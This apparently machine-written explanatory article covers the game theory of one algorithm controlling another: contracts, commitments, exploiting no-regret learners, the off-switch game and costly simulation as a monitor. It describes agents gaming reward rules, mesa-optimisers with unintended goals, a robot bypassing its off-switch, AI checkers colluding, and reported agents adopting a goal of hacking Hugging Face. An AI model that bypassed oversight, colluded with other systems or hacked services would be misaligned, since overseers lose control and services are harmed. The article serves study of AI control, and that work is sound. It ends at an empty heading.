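# How one algorithm can control another with different goals, and game theory between programs that read each other's code

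## What does it mean for one algorithm to control another?

Controlling one algorithm with another is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial systems reliable and under human direction. The problem is how one algorithm, the *controller*, can get another, the *agent*, to serve the controller's *objective* (the quantity it optimises) when the agent may be optimising for something else. For example, a program that schedules deliveries might leave the choice of routes to a second program. If the scheduler's objective is punctuality and the route planner's is low fuel use, the scheduler has to get punctual routes from a program that searches for fuel-efficient ones. Most of the relevant theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose.

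### Origin of the problem

Richard Mallah stated the problem in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey he wrote as input for a meeting that year. In a three-sentence entry titled "Controlling Another Algorithm", he wrote that agents may begin to generate subagents automatically as they become more advanced. He called control "trivial with simple fixed algorithms", but knew of "extremely little research" on the general case, in which the second algorithm may have its own optimisation criteria. The only reference he gave for this was a 2016 discussion with Andrew Critch, who researches the mathematics of interacting agents.

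The third sentence of the entry points to open-source game theory, which Mallah described elsewhere in the survey as the study of optimal decisions among agents that can see each other's source code. He thought it useful for modelling one agent that controls another, particularly when an agent creates a second agent that it will have to trust. This is a special case of the control problem, since each side knows the other's code, and it has received much more mathematical attention than the general problem. The theory also applies to human institutions, since a company that reads another company's bylaws is in a similar position to a program that reads another program. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that Kalai and colleagues had used the theory in 2010 mainly to represent commitments between institutions.

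### Why an optimiser is harder to control than a fixed algorithm

If the route planner is a fixed algorithm, such as one that always returns the shortest path, the scheduler only has to learn which inputs produce which routes. It can then supply the inputs that produce the routes it needs, without changing the planner.

A planner that optimises is different, because it takes any rule the scheduler imposes into account when choosing a plan. Suppose the scheduler deducts points for every parcel delivered after noon. The planner may find punctual routes, or it may find that it scores better by leaving the distant parcels off the plan. Its behaviour before the rule existed is then a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards, so the scheduler has to predict how the planner will respond to a rule before choosing it.

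*Discovering Agents* (2022) formalises this difference by defining agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the way their actions influence the world changes. It also gives an experimental procedure that can, in principle and under some assumptions, establish whether a given system is an agent. An informal version of the definition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adds the condition that the system would adapt if it were aware of the change. This matters for control because an agent cannot adapt to a rule it does not know about, so control can depend as much on the agent's knowledge of the controller as on the controller's knowledge of the agent.

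Adaptation can also come from experience. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) shows this with two learning programs that play a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each program has a human user, who tells it what the outcomes are worth. Over many rounds, the programs approach a stable average pattern of play. To get more than this pattern offers, a user must first cause the opposing program to change its play and then take advantage of the change. The opposing program responds to the moves played against it, not directly to the user's payoffs, so he must influence it through those moves, which requires understanding how it learns.

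### Two ways in which such an agent arises

Mallah had in mind a program that spawns a subagent. Hierarchical reinforcement learning already has this structure. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding what it does. In the hierarchical version, a high-level program works with abstract strategies and receives occasional rewards from above. It delegates concrete work to lower-level programs and generates artificial rewards for them. Mallah called this arrangement something of a microcosm of AI safety, since the subagents can do things that do not serve the goals of the agent above them. The artificial reward is a rule in the sense of the delivery example, and the lower-level program learns whatever scores well under it.

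Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, mentions that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent, not from a human. The case shows that a goal can spread from one program to many, but it is weaker evidence about control, because giving other programs a goal does not by itself enable a program to redirect or stop them.

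The other way is through training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a training process that searches through possible settings of a neural network for one that performs well. It calls this process the base optimiser and the criterion used for selection the base objective. The network that training finds may itself be an optimiser, meaning a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is an objective that happened to produce good results in training, and no programmer writes it down.

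Their example is a program that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective is to reach a door, but in these mazes reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so training does not favor one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained program may head for the red objects, still navigating as skillfully as before. The base objective has no influence after training, because the finished network's output depends only on what is inside the network.

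Hubinger and colleagues used "mesa-optimiser" to mean the network as a whole, not a subagent within it. They treated the base optimiser as a plain algorithm, not as an intelligent agent that decides to create another, although they thought some of their considerations would apply in that case too. Such a training process alters the network's parameters according to performance, without making offers or threats. In the maze, even complete power over those parameters does not secure the intended objective. Their argument was deliberately theoretical, and they held that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They established that the mismatch can occur, but did not establish how often it does.

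Hubinger and colleagues also differ from *Discovering Agents* in defining an optimiser by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search; its human designer did the searching. A table of prepared answers, one for each rule the controller has tried, could also look adaptive from outside without optimising anything. For the controller, the first question is whether the agent adapts. But the agent's internal structure matters for predicting what it will do under an untried rule, because a search can produce an answer that the table doesn't contain.

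### What a controller may lack

A controller may not share the agent's objective, may not know enough about the agent, and may be unable to bind itself or the agent to a course of action.

If the agent and the controller had the same objectives, there would still be errors and misunderstandings, but the agent would have no reason to work around the controller's rules. The scheduler may not know what the planner optimises, how its code works, or what it will do in a particular case, and knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing the others. Critch and colleagues distinguish the game that agents play from the game among the designers who choose those agents, and they argue that designers can read the full code of simple agents and still fail to predict the outcome of a single encounter. More capable agents are even harder to predict. Mallah noted that an agent building a more intelligent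 successor cannot compute every path the successor might take and has to reason about it abstractly.

The controller's power to bind itself is the least obvious of the three. A controller has this power if it can make a promise or a threat that it will certainly carry out, and this may be just as useful as being able to shut down or rewrite the agent. For example, if a scheduler offers a bonus for punctual routes but could withhold it once the parcels have arrived, the planner has little reason to change its plan.

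This division resembles one in Critch and Krueger (2020). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* names three human abilities on which successful delegation to AI systems depends. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction is conveying to it what it should do, and control is retaining or regaining command of the situation when the other two fail, for instance by shutting the system down. Comprehension corresponds closely to knowledge of the agent. Instruction fits less well, because an agent with its own objective may understand an instruction perfectly and gain nothing by following it. Control in ARCHES includes power over the system but not the controller's power to commit itself to a course of action. The two divisions differ because Critch and Krueger wanted arguments that do not depend on viewing AI systems as agents,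 whereas here the difficulty comes from the agent's own optimisation.

The three shortages also suggest an order for the questions about control. The first is how much a controller can achieve with incentives alone, when it neither shares the agent's objective nor can read its code. The next is what changes when the controller can read or simulate the agent, while the agent cannot read the controller. Once each can read the other, each program's code becomes a sort of promise to the other. The questions are then whether programs can use such promises to cooperate if they are not identical and have limited time to compute, what makes the promises binding, and who gains from them. A controller with several agents must also decide whether to let them read one another at all.

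### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory makes these questions precise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. The payoff expresses the player's objective. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. This section uses the standard payoffs, with the first player's payoff listed first:

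| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting alone (3) beats mutual cooperation (2), which beats mutual defection (0), which beats cooperating alone (−1). With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does.

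A player may also choose at random. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action. If the first player cooperates with probability x and the other, independently, with probability y, the first player's expected payoff is

2xy − x(1 − y) + 3(1 − x)y = 3y − x.

The three terms on the left stand for mutual cooperation, cooperating alone and defecting alone, and mutual defection adds nothing. By the same reasoning, the other player's expected payoff is 3x − y.

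A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Since 3y − x falls as x rises, the first player's best response is x = 0, or defection, for every value of y. Cooperation is therefore *dominated*, meaning that another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The only one here is x = y = 0, which gives each player 0, although x = y = 1 would give each of them 2. Randomising does not help, because at x = y = ½ each player's expected payoff is 1, and either could raise its own to 1.5 by defecting.

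The theory predicts that rational players defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues contrast this prediction with reports on the Hugging Face incident, which describe agents that ended their own runs to obtain information for others, apparently to their own disadvantage. The reports do not refute the prediction, because it takes the payoffs as given. An agent whose objective includes the other agents' success is not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody wrote down these agents' payoffs in advance.

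The *minimax value* is the payoff that a player can secure even when the others try to minimize it. Here the other player does this by setting y = 0, which leaves the first player with −x, so the best it can secure is 0. Both players do better than this whenever 3y > x and 3x > y. Mutual cooperation satisfies both conditions, but so do many unequal arrangements. With x = 1 and y = ½, for example, the first player expects 0.5 and the other 2.5. Players who agree to avoid mutual defection can therefore still disagree about which of these arrangements to adopt.

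Now let the first player be a controller and the other its agent. The agent's cooperation raises the controller's payoff by 3 and lowers the agent's by 1. If the agent's objective were the sum of the two payoffs, 2x + 2y, it would cooperate unprompted. With the objective 3x − y, it defects. A controller that knows this objective can predict the defection, but the prediction alone doesn't raise its payoff. It has to change the problem the agent faces, for example by paying the agent more than 1 for cooperating.

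The controller can also make a *commitment*, a binding choice of future behaviour that may depend on what others do or are. An unconditional commitment does not help in this game. If the controller binds itself to cooperate with probability x, the agent's best response is still to defect, and the controller receives −x. The most it can get by committing first unconditionally, which game theorists call the Stackelberg value, is therefore 0. But if the controller commits to cooperating exactly when the agent does, the agent gets 3 − 1 = 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

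For this to work, the agent must be able to rely on the commitment and the controller must be able to predict what the agent will do, even though neither sees the other's action before choosing. Levine observes that people, who have only partial access to one another's intentions, use contracts, treaties and audits to make commitments credible. Programs can show each other their code, so a program can cooperate on the condition that it verifies the other's cooperation. Each player then chooses a program instead of an action, and a pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player gains by switching to a different one. The equilibrium may not be what a controller outside the game wants. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other, where mutual cooperation is collusion against whoever relies on the check.

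## How can a controller steer an agent whose code it cannot read?

A controller that cannot look inside an agent can still change what the agent gains from its choices. Economists have studied this since about 1970 as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here, the controller) relies on an agent whose interests differ from its own. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) analyses the case in which the principal sees the result of the agent's work but not the work itself. In one example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine is likely to run, but so does chance, so an early breakdown does not prove that he was lazy. Economists call the resulting incentive problem *moral hazard*.

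*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies the model to software. In its example, a brand uses an AI agent to create marketing content. Providers of such agents usually charge by the amount of text or by subscription, but a contract could instead tie payment to profit or audience engagement.

### Paying for results

The controller first announces a payment for each possible outcome. The agent then chooses an action, which the controller doesn't see, and bears its cost. The action and chance together determine the outcome, and the controller pays what it announced for that outcome.

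Suppose that success is worth 10 to the controller and failure is worth nothing. The agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if it makes an effort and 0.2 if it does not, and effort costs it 3. Payments cannot be negative, a condition known as *limited liability*, so the controller can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the agent. If it pays b for success and nothing for failure, the agent expects 0.8b − 3 with effort and 0.2b without. It makes the effort if

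0.8b − 3 ≥ 0.2b, or b ≥ 5.

At b = 5 the agent is indifferent, and by the usual convention it then does what the controller prefers. Paying for failure as well would narrow the gap between the two payments, and the controller would have to raise the bonus to restore it. The cheapest contract that induces effort therefore pays 5 for success and nothing for failure. The table gives the expected payoffs with and without this contract when success is worth 10 and when it is worth 6.

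| | Controller | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success worth 10, no bonus | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Success worth 10, bonus of 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Success worth 6, no bonus | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Success worth 6, bonus of 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

When success is worth 10, the bonus doubles the controller's payoff. When it is worth 6, the controller does better without the bonus, although effort would raise the total payoff from 1.2 to 1.8. Effort raises the total whenever success is worth more than 5, but the controller pays for it only when success is worth about 6.67 or more. Between these values, the controller forgoes effort that would raise the total because the bonus would give too much of the gain to the agent.

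The ban on fines causes this loss. With a bonus of 4 for success and a fine of 1 for failure, the agent would still make the effort, and its expected payoff would be 0. The controller would keep the whole surplus, so it would pay for effort whenever effort was worth its cost. Holmström assumed a risk-averse agent because, he noted, moral hazard poses no problem for a risk-neutral one, which cares only about its average payoff. The agent in this example is risk-neutral but, like a program without assets of its own, cannot pay a fine.

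The controller can also reduce the loss by observing more. Suppose it has an automatic check that the work passes with probability 0.8 after effort and 0.2 without, independently of whether the work succeeds. The controller now pays 5 only if the work both succeeds and passes. This happens with probability 0.64 with effort and 0.04 without, so effort raises the expected bonus by 3, exactly its cost. The expected payment falls from 4 to 3.2. If success is worth 6, the controller now gets 1.6 by paying for effort, and the agent gets 0.2 instead of nothing. Holmström proved for his own model that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. In this example, whether both gain depends on what success is worth. If it is worth 10, the agent would have made the effort even without the check, which only reduces the agent's payoff from 1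 to 0.2.

All these calculations use the agent's cost of effort and its chances of success. Holmström (2016) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that the basic model assumes the two parties know each other's utility functions and agree about the probabilities, so the principal can forecast what the agent will do. The controller therefore needs to know the agent's objective, though not its code. A small mistake about the cost can leave the controller worse off than if it had offered no bonus. If effort actually costs 3.3, a bonus of 5 no longer induces it, but the controller still pays when the agent succeeds by luck, and its payoff falls to 1. Offering 5.5 would have lowered its payoff by only 0.4 compared with the original plan. Dütting and colleagues likewise warn that optimal contracts rely on perfect knowledge of costs and probabilities and are sensitive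 to small changes in them.

They suggest simpler contracts as a remedy. A *linear* contract gives the agent a fixed share of whatever the controller gains. The bonus of 5 is linear because it is half of 10. With only two outcomes the best contract is always linear, but with more outcomes it may not be. In an example with three outcomes, Dütting and colleagues calculate that the controller gets 3 from the best linear contract and 3.5 from the best contract of any kind.

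The linear contract has an advantage when the controller does not know everything the agent can do. Dütting and colleagues describe a model by Carroll in which the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the best guarantee against all the others. A linear contract provides that guarantee under a broad range of assumptions. In the example above, an agent with a half share can secure an expected payoff of 1 by making an effort. It will prefer an unforeseen action only if that action earns it a payment of at least 1, in which case the controller's half is also at least 1. This guarantee is small, but a bonus for each parcel marked as delivered offers none, because the agent may find a way to mark parcels without delivering them.

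A shared gain protects the controller only if the controller can measure it. In his lecture, Holmström mentioned Wells Fargo, an American bank where strong but misaligned incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses. After 25 years of work on incentives, he thought firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives internally, and sometimes not pay for performance at all.

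### Moving first

A contract is a commitment to pay, but a controller that has nothing to pay with may still be able to commit to its own actions. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) illustrates this with a game in which a leader chooses the row and a follower chooses the column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
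| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader prefers Up whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down before the follower moves, the follower plays Right, and the leader gets 2.

A random commitment is even better. Suppose the leader commits to playing Up with probability p. The follower then expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it plays Right as long as p is below ½. The leader's expected payoff is

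3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p,

which is 2.49 at p = 0.49. At p = ½ the follower is indifferent, and on the usual assumption that it breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets 2.5. This is the Stackelberg value of the game.

The leader gains only if it cannot change its mind. Once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would rather play Up for certain and collect 3, and a follower that expects this will play Left. As with contracts, the leader must also know the follower's payoffs. If the follower's payoff from Up and Left is really 1.1, the follower prefers Left against the even mixture, and the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. A leader that is unsure of the payoffs can leave a margin by playing Up less often. If it plays Up with probability 0.4, it expects 2.4, and the follower still prefers Right as long as its payoff from Up and Left is below 1.5.

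The best commitment is easy to compute when the payoffs are known. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the mixture that gives the leader the highest payoff while keeping that action a best response for the follower. The leader then picks the best of these mixtures. Each search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Conitzer and Sandholm studied this method in 2006, and Dütting and colleagues describe the same procedure for contracts, with payments in place of mixtures. Conitzer and Korzhyk mention that security services have used such techniques, for example to randomise the placement of checkpoints and dog units at Los Angeles International Airport.

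*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) examines the case where a controller can commit to both actions and payments. Payments help even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an unconditional commitment to an action gains the controller nothing. If the controller commits to defect and to pay the agent 1 for cooperating, it receives 3 when the agent cooperates and keeps 2 after the payment. The payment offsets the 1 that the agent loses by cooperating alone, so the agent ends with 0, as it would under mutual defection.

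With several agents, the controller can also choose what to tell each of them. Conitzer and Korzhyk imagine the manager of a wildlife refuge who wants a lion to come out into the open at one of two places. The lion avoids people and has a safe hiding place, while a photographer would like to find the lion but would rather stay at home than search in vain. The manager's best commitment is to toss a coin to decide which place to visit and privately recommend the other to the lion. The lion can safely follow the recommendation, and the photographer stays at home because she has only an even chance of guessing right. The manager does better this way than by committing to choose between the places at random, with any probabilities, and making no recommendations. The advantage would disappear if the photographer could learn what the manager had told the lion, so the controller here needs to keep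 its agents from sharing information.

### Agents that learn from experience

The follower in these examples knows what the leader has committed to. An agent that learns by repetition can respond to an unannounced policy if the controller follows it long enough.

Game theorists measure the quality of such learning by *regret*. Suppose the agent has earned a total of 580 over 1,000 rounds. Against the same controller moves, playing Right in every round would have earned 600, and no other single action would have earned more. The agent's regret is therefore 20, or 0.02 per round. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Despite the name, its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

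Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a player who plans ahead, the optimiser, can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value, whichever no-regret algorithm the opponent uses, provided that none of the opponent's actions is even weakly dominated. In the leader's game above, the controller plays Up with probability 0.49 in every round. Each time the agent plays Left, it earns 0.02 less on average than it would with Right. If it did this in a fixed share of the rounds, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which the algorithm rules out. So the agent plays Right in almost all rounds, and the controller averages about 2.49 without making a binding promise.

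In that game the controller can't get more than 2.5 per round in the long run. Deng and colleagues proved that the controller also can't beat the Stackelberg value when the learner has only two actions, or when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. When the learner has three actions, the controller can sometimes do better, as a second game shows. The controller chooses the row, and its payoff again comes first. The 0.01 stands for a small positive number that can shrink in their proof.

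| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. If the optimiser commits to Bottom with a probability above ½, the learner plays Middle and the optimiser loses 2. If the probability is ½ or lower, the optimiser's expected payoff is at most 0 in every column.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and, for simplicity, the learner always picks the action with the highest total, counting what each action would have earned in every past round. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, and the optimiser gets almost nothing. The totals are then 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The optimiser now switches to Bottom. Within a few rounds the total for Left falls below zero, and the learner moves to Right, where the optimiser earns 2 per round. Middle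 would now be much better for the learner, but its total starts at −500 and rises by only 1 per round, so it does not catch up until the end. The optimiser averages almost 1 per round over the whole game.

The learner has hardly any regret at the end, because no single action played throughout would have earned it more than about 0. Its mistake shows only when we compare what it earned in the rounds where it played Right with what Middle would have earned in those rounds. *Swap regret* captures such mistakes by measuring how much the learner could have gained by replacing each action with another in all the rounds where it played that action. Deng and colleagues proved that, in any game, the optimiser cannot average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. They also cite Blum and Mansour's method for turning a no-regret algorithm into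 a no-swap-regret one, which the agent's designer can use to remove this weakness.

To exploit the weakness, the optimiser has to know the learner's payoffs and that the learner favours actions with good past totals. Several popular no-regret algorithms behave this way, and Deng and colleagues call such algorithms *mean-based*. The optimiser can predict almost every move from the totals, without reading the code. But it does have to know when the game ends. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Middle would overtake Right, and the optimiser would lose 2 in every further round. How to compute the best schedule of moves in an arbitrary game was an open problem in 2019. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examine how hard this problem is.

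In this theory, either party can be the optimiser. If the controller adjusts its payments by trial and error and the agent plans ahead, the agent can steer the controller.

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues found the best contract over time for an agent that learns in this way and whose work either succeeds or fails. At a certain point, the controller changes its offer. The agent then goes into what they call a free fall through its possible actions, and for a while the controller gets results without paying for them.

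Suppose, for example, that success is again worth 10, but the agent now has three options. High effort costs it 2 and succeeds with probability 0.6, low effort costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4, and no effort costs nothing and never succeeds. The best fixed contract gives the controller 3 per round, either with a bonus of 2.5 and low effort or with a bonus of 5 and high effort. Now suppose the controller offers a bonus of 5 for the first half of the game and nothing for the second half. In the first half, the agent makes a high effort, the controller gets 3 per round, and the agent's running totals for high and low effort each rise by 1 per round. In the second half, the total for high effort falls by 2 per round and the total for low effort by 1. An agent that follows these totals switches to low effort and continues until the last round, when the total for low effort reaches zero.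 The controller gets 4 per round in the second half without paying a bonus, so it averages 3.5 over the whole game.

In this example the agent loses in the second half what it gained in the first, but Guruganesh and colleagues proved that such a contract can leave both sides better off than the best fixed one. They also found that the controller's advantage depends on how well it knows the length of the game. With only two levels of effort, as in the first contract above, the trick doesn't help the controller. A higher bonus gets the agent to work some rounds unpaid, but a short calculation shows that the controller's average stays at 4.

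### Contracts between trained programs

Trained neural networks may not satisfy the exact conditions these theorems place on agents, so it matters whether contracts also work in experiments. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov et al., 2024) sets up a general framework for this. The agent learns to act in an environment where each decision affects the next, and the principal learns a series of contracts that guide the agent. Earlier work on learning contracts mostly covered a single round or made strict assumptions about the agent.

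*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tests a simpler arrangement with language models. The principal offers the agent a share of the reward and has to find the best share by trial and error. In one experiment, the agent worked on mathematics problems using two sizes of Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The principal chose among 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes and settled on one close to what theory predicted. A second pair of models gave similar results. This is evidence that a controller can find a good contract without being told the agent's costs. However, the agent had finished training before the principal began and did not change afterwards, so the experiment does not test what happens when the agent keeps learning. In that case, either side may be able to mislead the other.

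Contracts of this kind also deal with one controller and its agent. When two controllers each send an agent into the same game, perfect control may not be enough. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes failures of control, where an agent does not act in line with its own controller's preferences, from failures of cooperation, where the agents do not work well together.

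The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that control and cooperation can each fail while the other succeeds. If both agents faithfully maximise their own controllers' payoffs, control is perfect, but both agents defect and each controller gets 0. If both agents disregard their instructions and maximise the sum of the two payoffs, they cooperate and each controller gets 2. If only one agent maximises the sum while the other stays faithful, the first agent's controller gets −1 and the other gets 3. Each controller therefore has a reason to make its own agent more obedient, even though both controllers are worse off if both do so.

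### Why an agent might defer without being paid

So far, the agent has served the controller because it gained by doing so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an agent that already shares the controller's objective but is uncertain what that objective is. A robot is considering an action that affects a human. It can act at once without the human's oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

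Let U be the value of the action to the human, with 0 as the value of switching the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks that U is equally likely to be 4 or −2. If it acts at once, the expected value is 1. If it waits, a human who knows U allows the action if U is 4 and stops it if U is −2, so the expected value is 2. The robot counts the human's payoff as its own, so it waits. In general, the expected value of waiting is the average of the larger of U and 0, which is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching itself off.

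The robot has less reason to wait if it is more certain of U. If it knows that U is 4, waiting and acting are equally good. It also has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 2 − 3e, so the robot prefers to act once e exceeds one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed particular forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

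A shared objective may not be enough when the human and the robot see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this case. For example, the robot may have seen evidence that U is 4, while the human has not and would switch the robot off. By the robot's own calculation, it then serves the human better by bypassing the switch.

Now suppose that the robot's own payoff from the action is V, which is 1 on average and independent of U. The human still allows the action only when U is positive, which is half of the time. The robot expects ½ if it waits and 1 if it acts at once, so it bypasses the human. The veto no longer helps the robot, because the cases it removes are bad for the human but no worse for the robot than the others. Making the robot less certain about U or V does not change this, because its payoff does not depend on U and the human's decision carries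 no information about V.

The human would then have to pay the robot at least ½ for waiting, which makes this a contract problem again. To set the payment, the human needs to know how much the robot gains from the action. The human must also be able to withhold the payment after the robot bypasses the switch, which may be impossible if the action gives the robot control over the money.

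## What does a controller gain by reading or simulating its agent?

To set the right payment, a controller has to know what its agent wants. If it can read and run the agent's code, it can instead try to find out directly what the agent will do. Suppose that the agent cannot see the controller's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. One-way access avoids this problem.

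### Why code does not reveal behaviour for free

A scheduler cannot have a checker that reads any route planner and always reports correctly whether the planner will ever leave a parcel off a plan. For any program P, one can write a planner that runs P and, once P has finished, returns a plan with a parcel missing. This planner drops a parcel exactly when P finishes. A checker that was always right would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

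The theorem still allows a checker that sometimes answers "unknown". The controller can accept only the agents that pass, such as planners written without loops, or planners whose author supplies a proof of good behaviour that a simple program can verify. It will reject some agents that would have behaved well, and designers have to build their agents so that they can pass the check. This kind of checking is especially hard for an agent whose successor is more capable than itself.

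The controller can instead run the agent on the case at hand. If the agent always stops within a known time, this shows what it will do in that case, but there may be too many cases to try. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always stops, yet with 100 yes-or-no inputs it has about 10³⁰ possible cases. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The controller therefore has to choose which decisions to simulate.

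### A trust game with costly simulation

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give one player in an ordinary game, here the controller, an extra action. The controller can reduce its own payoff by c to simulate the agent, learn what it will do, and then choose the best response. They assume that the simulation predicts the agent's action perfectly, even when the agent chooses at random, and that the agent cannot react to being in a simulation. The controller must also be sure that the code it runs is the code that will later act, since the other side could supply fake code or change it afterwards.

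In a small trust game, the controller decides whether to entrust a task to the agent, and the agent either honours or betrays that trust. A controller that simulates the agent hands over the task only if it sees that the agent will honour the trust.

| | Agent honours | Agent betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Decline | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate | 1 − c, 1 | −c, 0 |

Without the last row, the agent has nothing to lose by betraying, so the controller declines and both get 0.

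Now suppose the controller can simulate, and the agent betrays with probability q. The controller expects (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q if it trusts blindly and (1 − q) − c if it simulates. It is indifferent between the two when

1 − 2q = 1 − q − c, or q = c.

Let the controller simulate with probability s and otherwise trust blindly. The agent gets 1 for certain if it honours the trust. If it betrays, it gets 2 when the controller trusts blindly and nothing when the controller simulates, so it is indifferent when

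2(1 − s) = 1, or s = ½.

If q = c and s = ½, neither player can gain by changing its strategy. The controller's payoff is 1 − 2c and the agent's is 1. The controller prefers this to declining as long as c is below ½.

With c = 0.1, the agent betrays in 10 of 100 encounters on average, and the controller simulates in 50. The controller catches 5 betrayals and suffers the other 5. It gains 90 from the honest encounters and loses 5 to betrayal and 5 to simulation, which leaves 80, or 0.8 per encounter. The agent gets 90 from the honest encounters and 10 from the 5 successful betrayals, an average of 1 per encounter.

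The controller can't eliminate betrayal by always simulating. If it always simulated, the agent would always honour the trust. The simulations would then never reveal anything, and the controller could save 0.1 each time by trusting without simulating, which would make betrayal attractive again. An equilibrium in which the agent never betrays exists only if simulation costs nothing, and it requires the controller to simulate at least half the time. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues think a cost of zero is unlikely in practice (*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, 2024). Even if the agent's owner paid for the check, the controller would be tempted to put in less effort and keep some of the money.

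Being able to simulate the agent makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the original equilibrium also remains. If c is 0.1 and the agent betrays at least 90% of the time, the expected benefit of simulating is no greater than c, so the controller declines.

If the payoff c that the controller gives up to simulate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the controller still simulates half the time, but the agent betrays in 1% of encounters instead of 10%. How often the controller simulates depends on the agent's payoff from a successful betrayal. If that payoff were 10 instead of 2, the controller would simulate 90% of the time, and the agent would still betray with probability c. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, in general, as c changes, the simulator's strategy in a given equilibrium stays the same and the other player's changes in proportion, except at a finite number of values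 of c where the equilibrium itself changes.

Just as oddly, a penalty for betrayal doesn't make the agent betray less often. If the agent loses 2 whenever the controller catches it, the controller needs to simulate only a quarter of the time to keep the agent indifferent. But the agent still betrays with probability c, and the controller's payoff is still 1 − 2c.

The controller does better if it can commit to how often it simulates the agent. If it commits to simulating slightly more than half the time, the agent always honours the trust, and at c = 0.1 the controller gets almost 0.95 instead of 0.8. If it also uses the penalty, it can simulate slightly more than a quarter of the time and get almost 0.975. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, a post on the game theory of testing, similarly argues that evaluation is much less useful without tools such as commitments and penalties.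 However, an agent that cannot read the controller's code has to learn of the commitment another way, such as from the controller's record of past simulations.

### When simulation helps and when it harms

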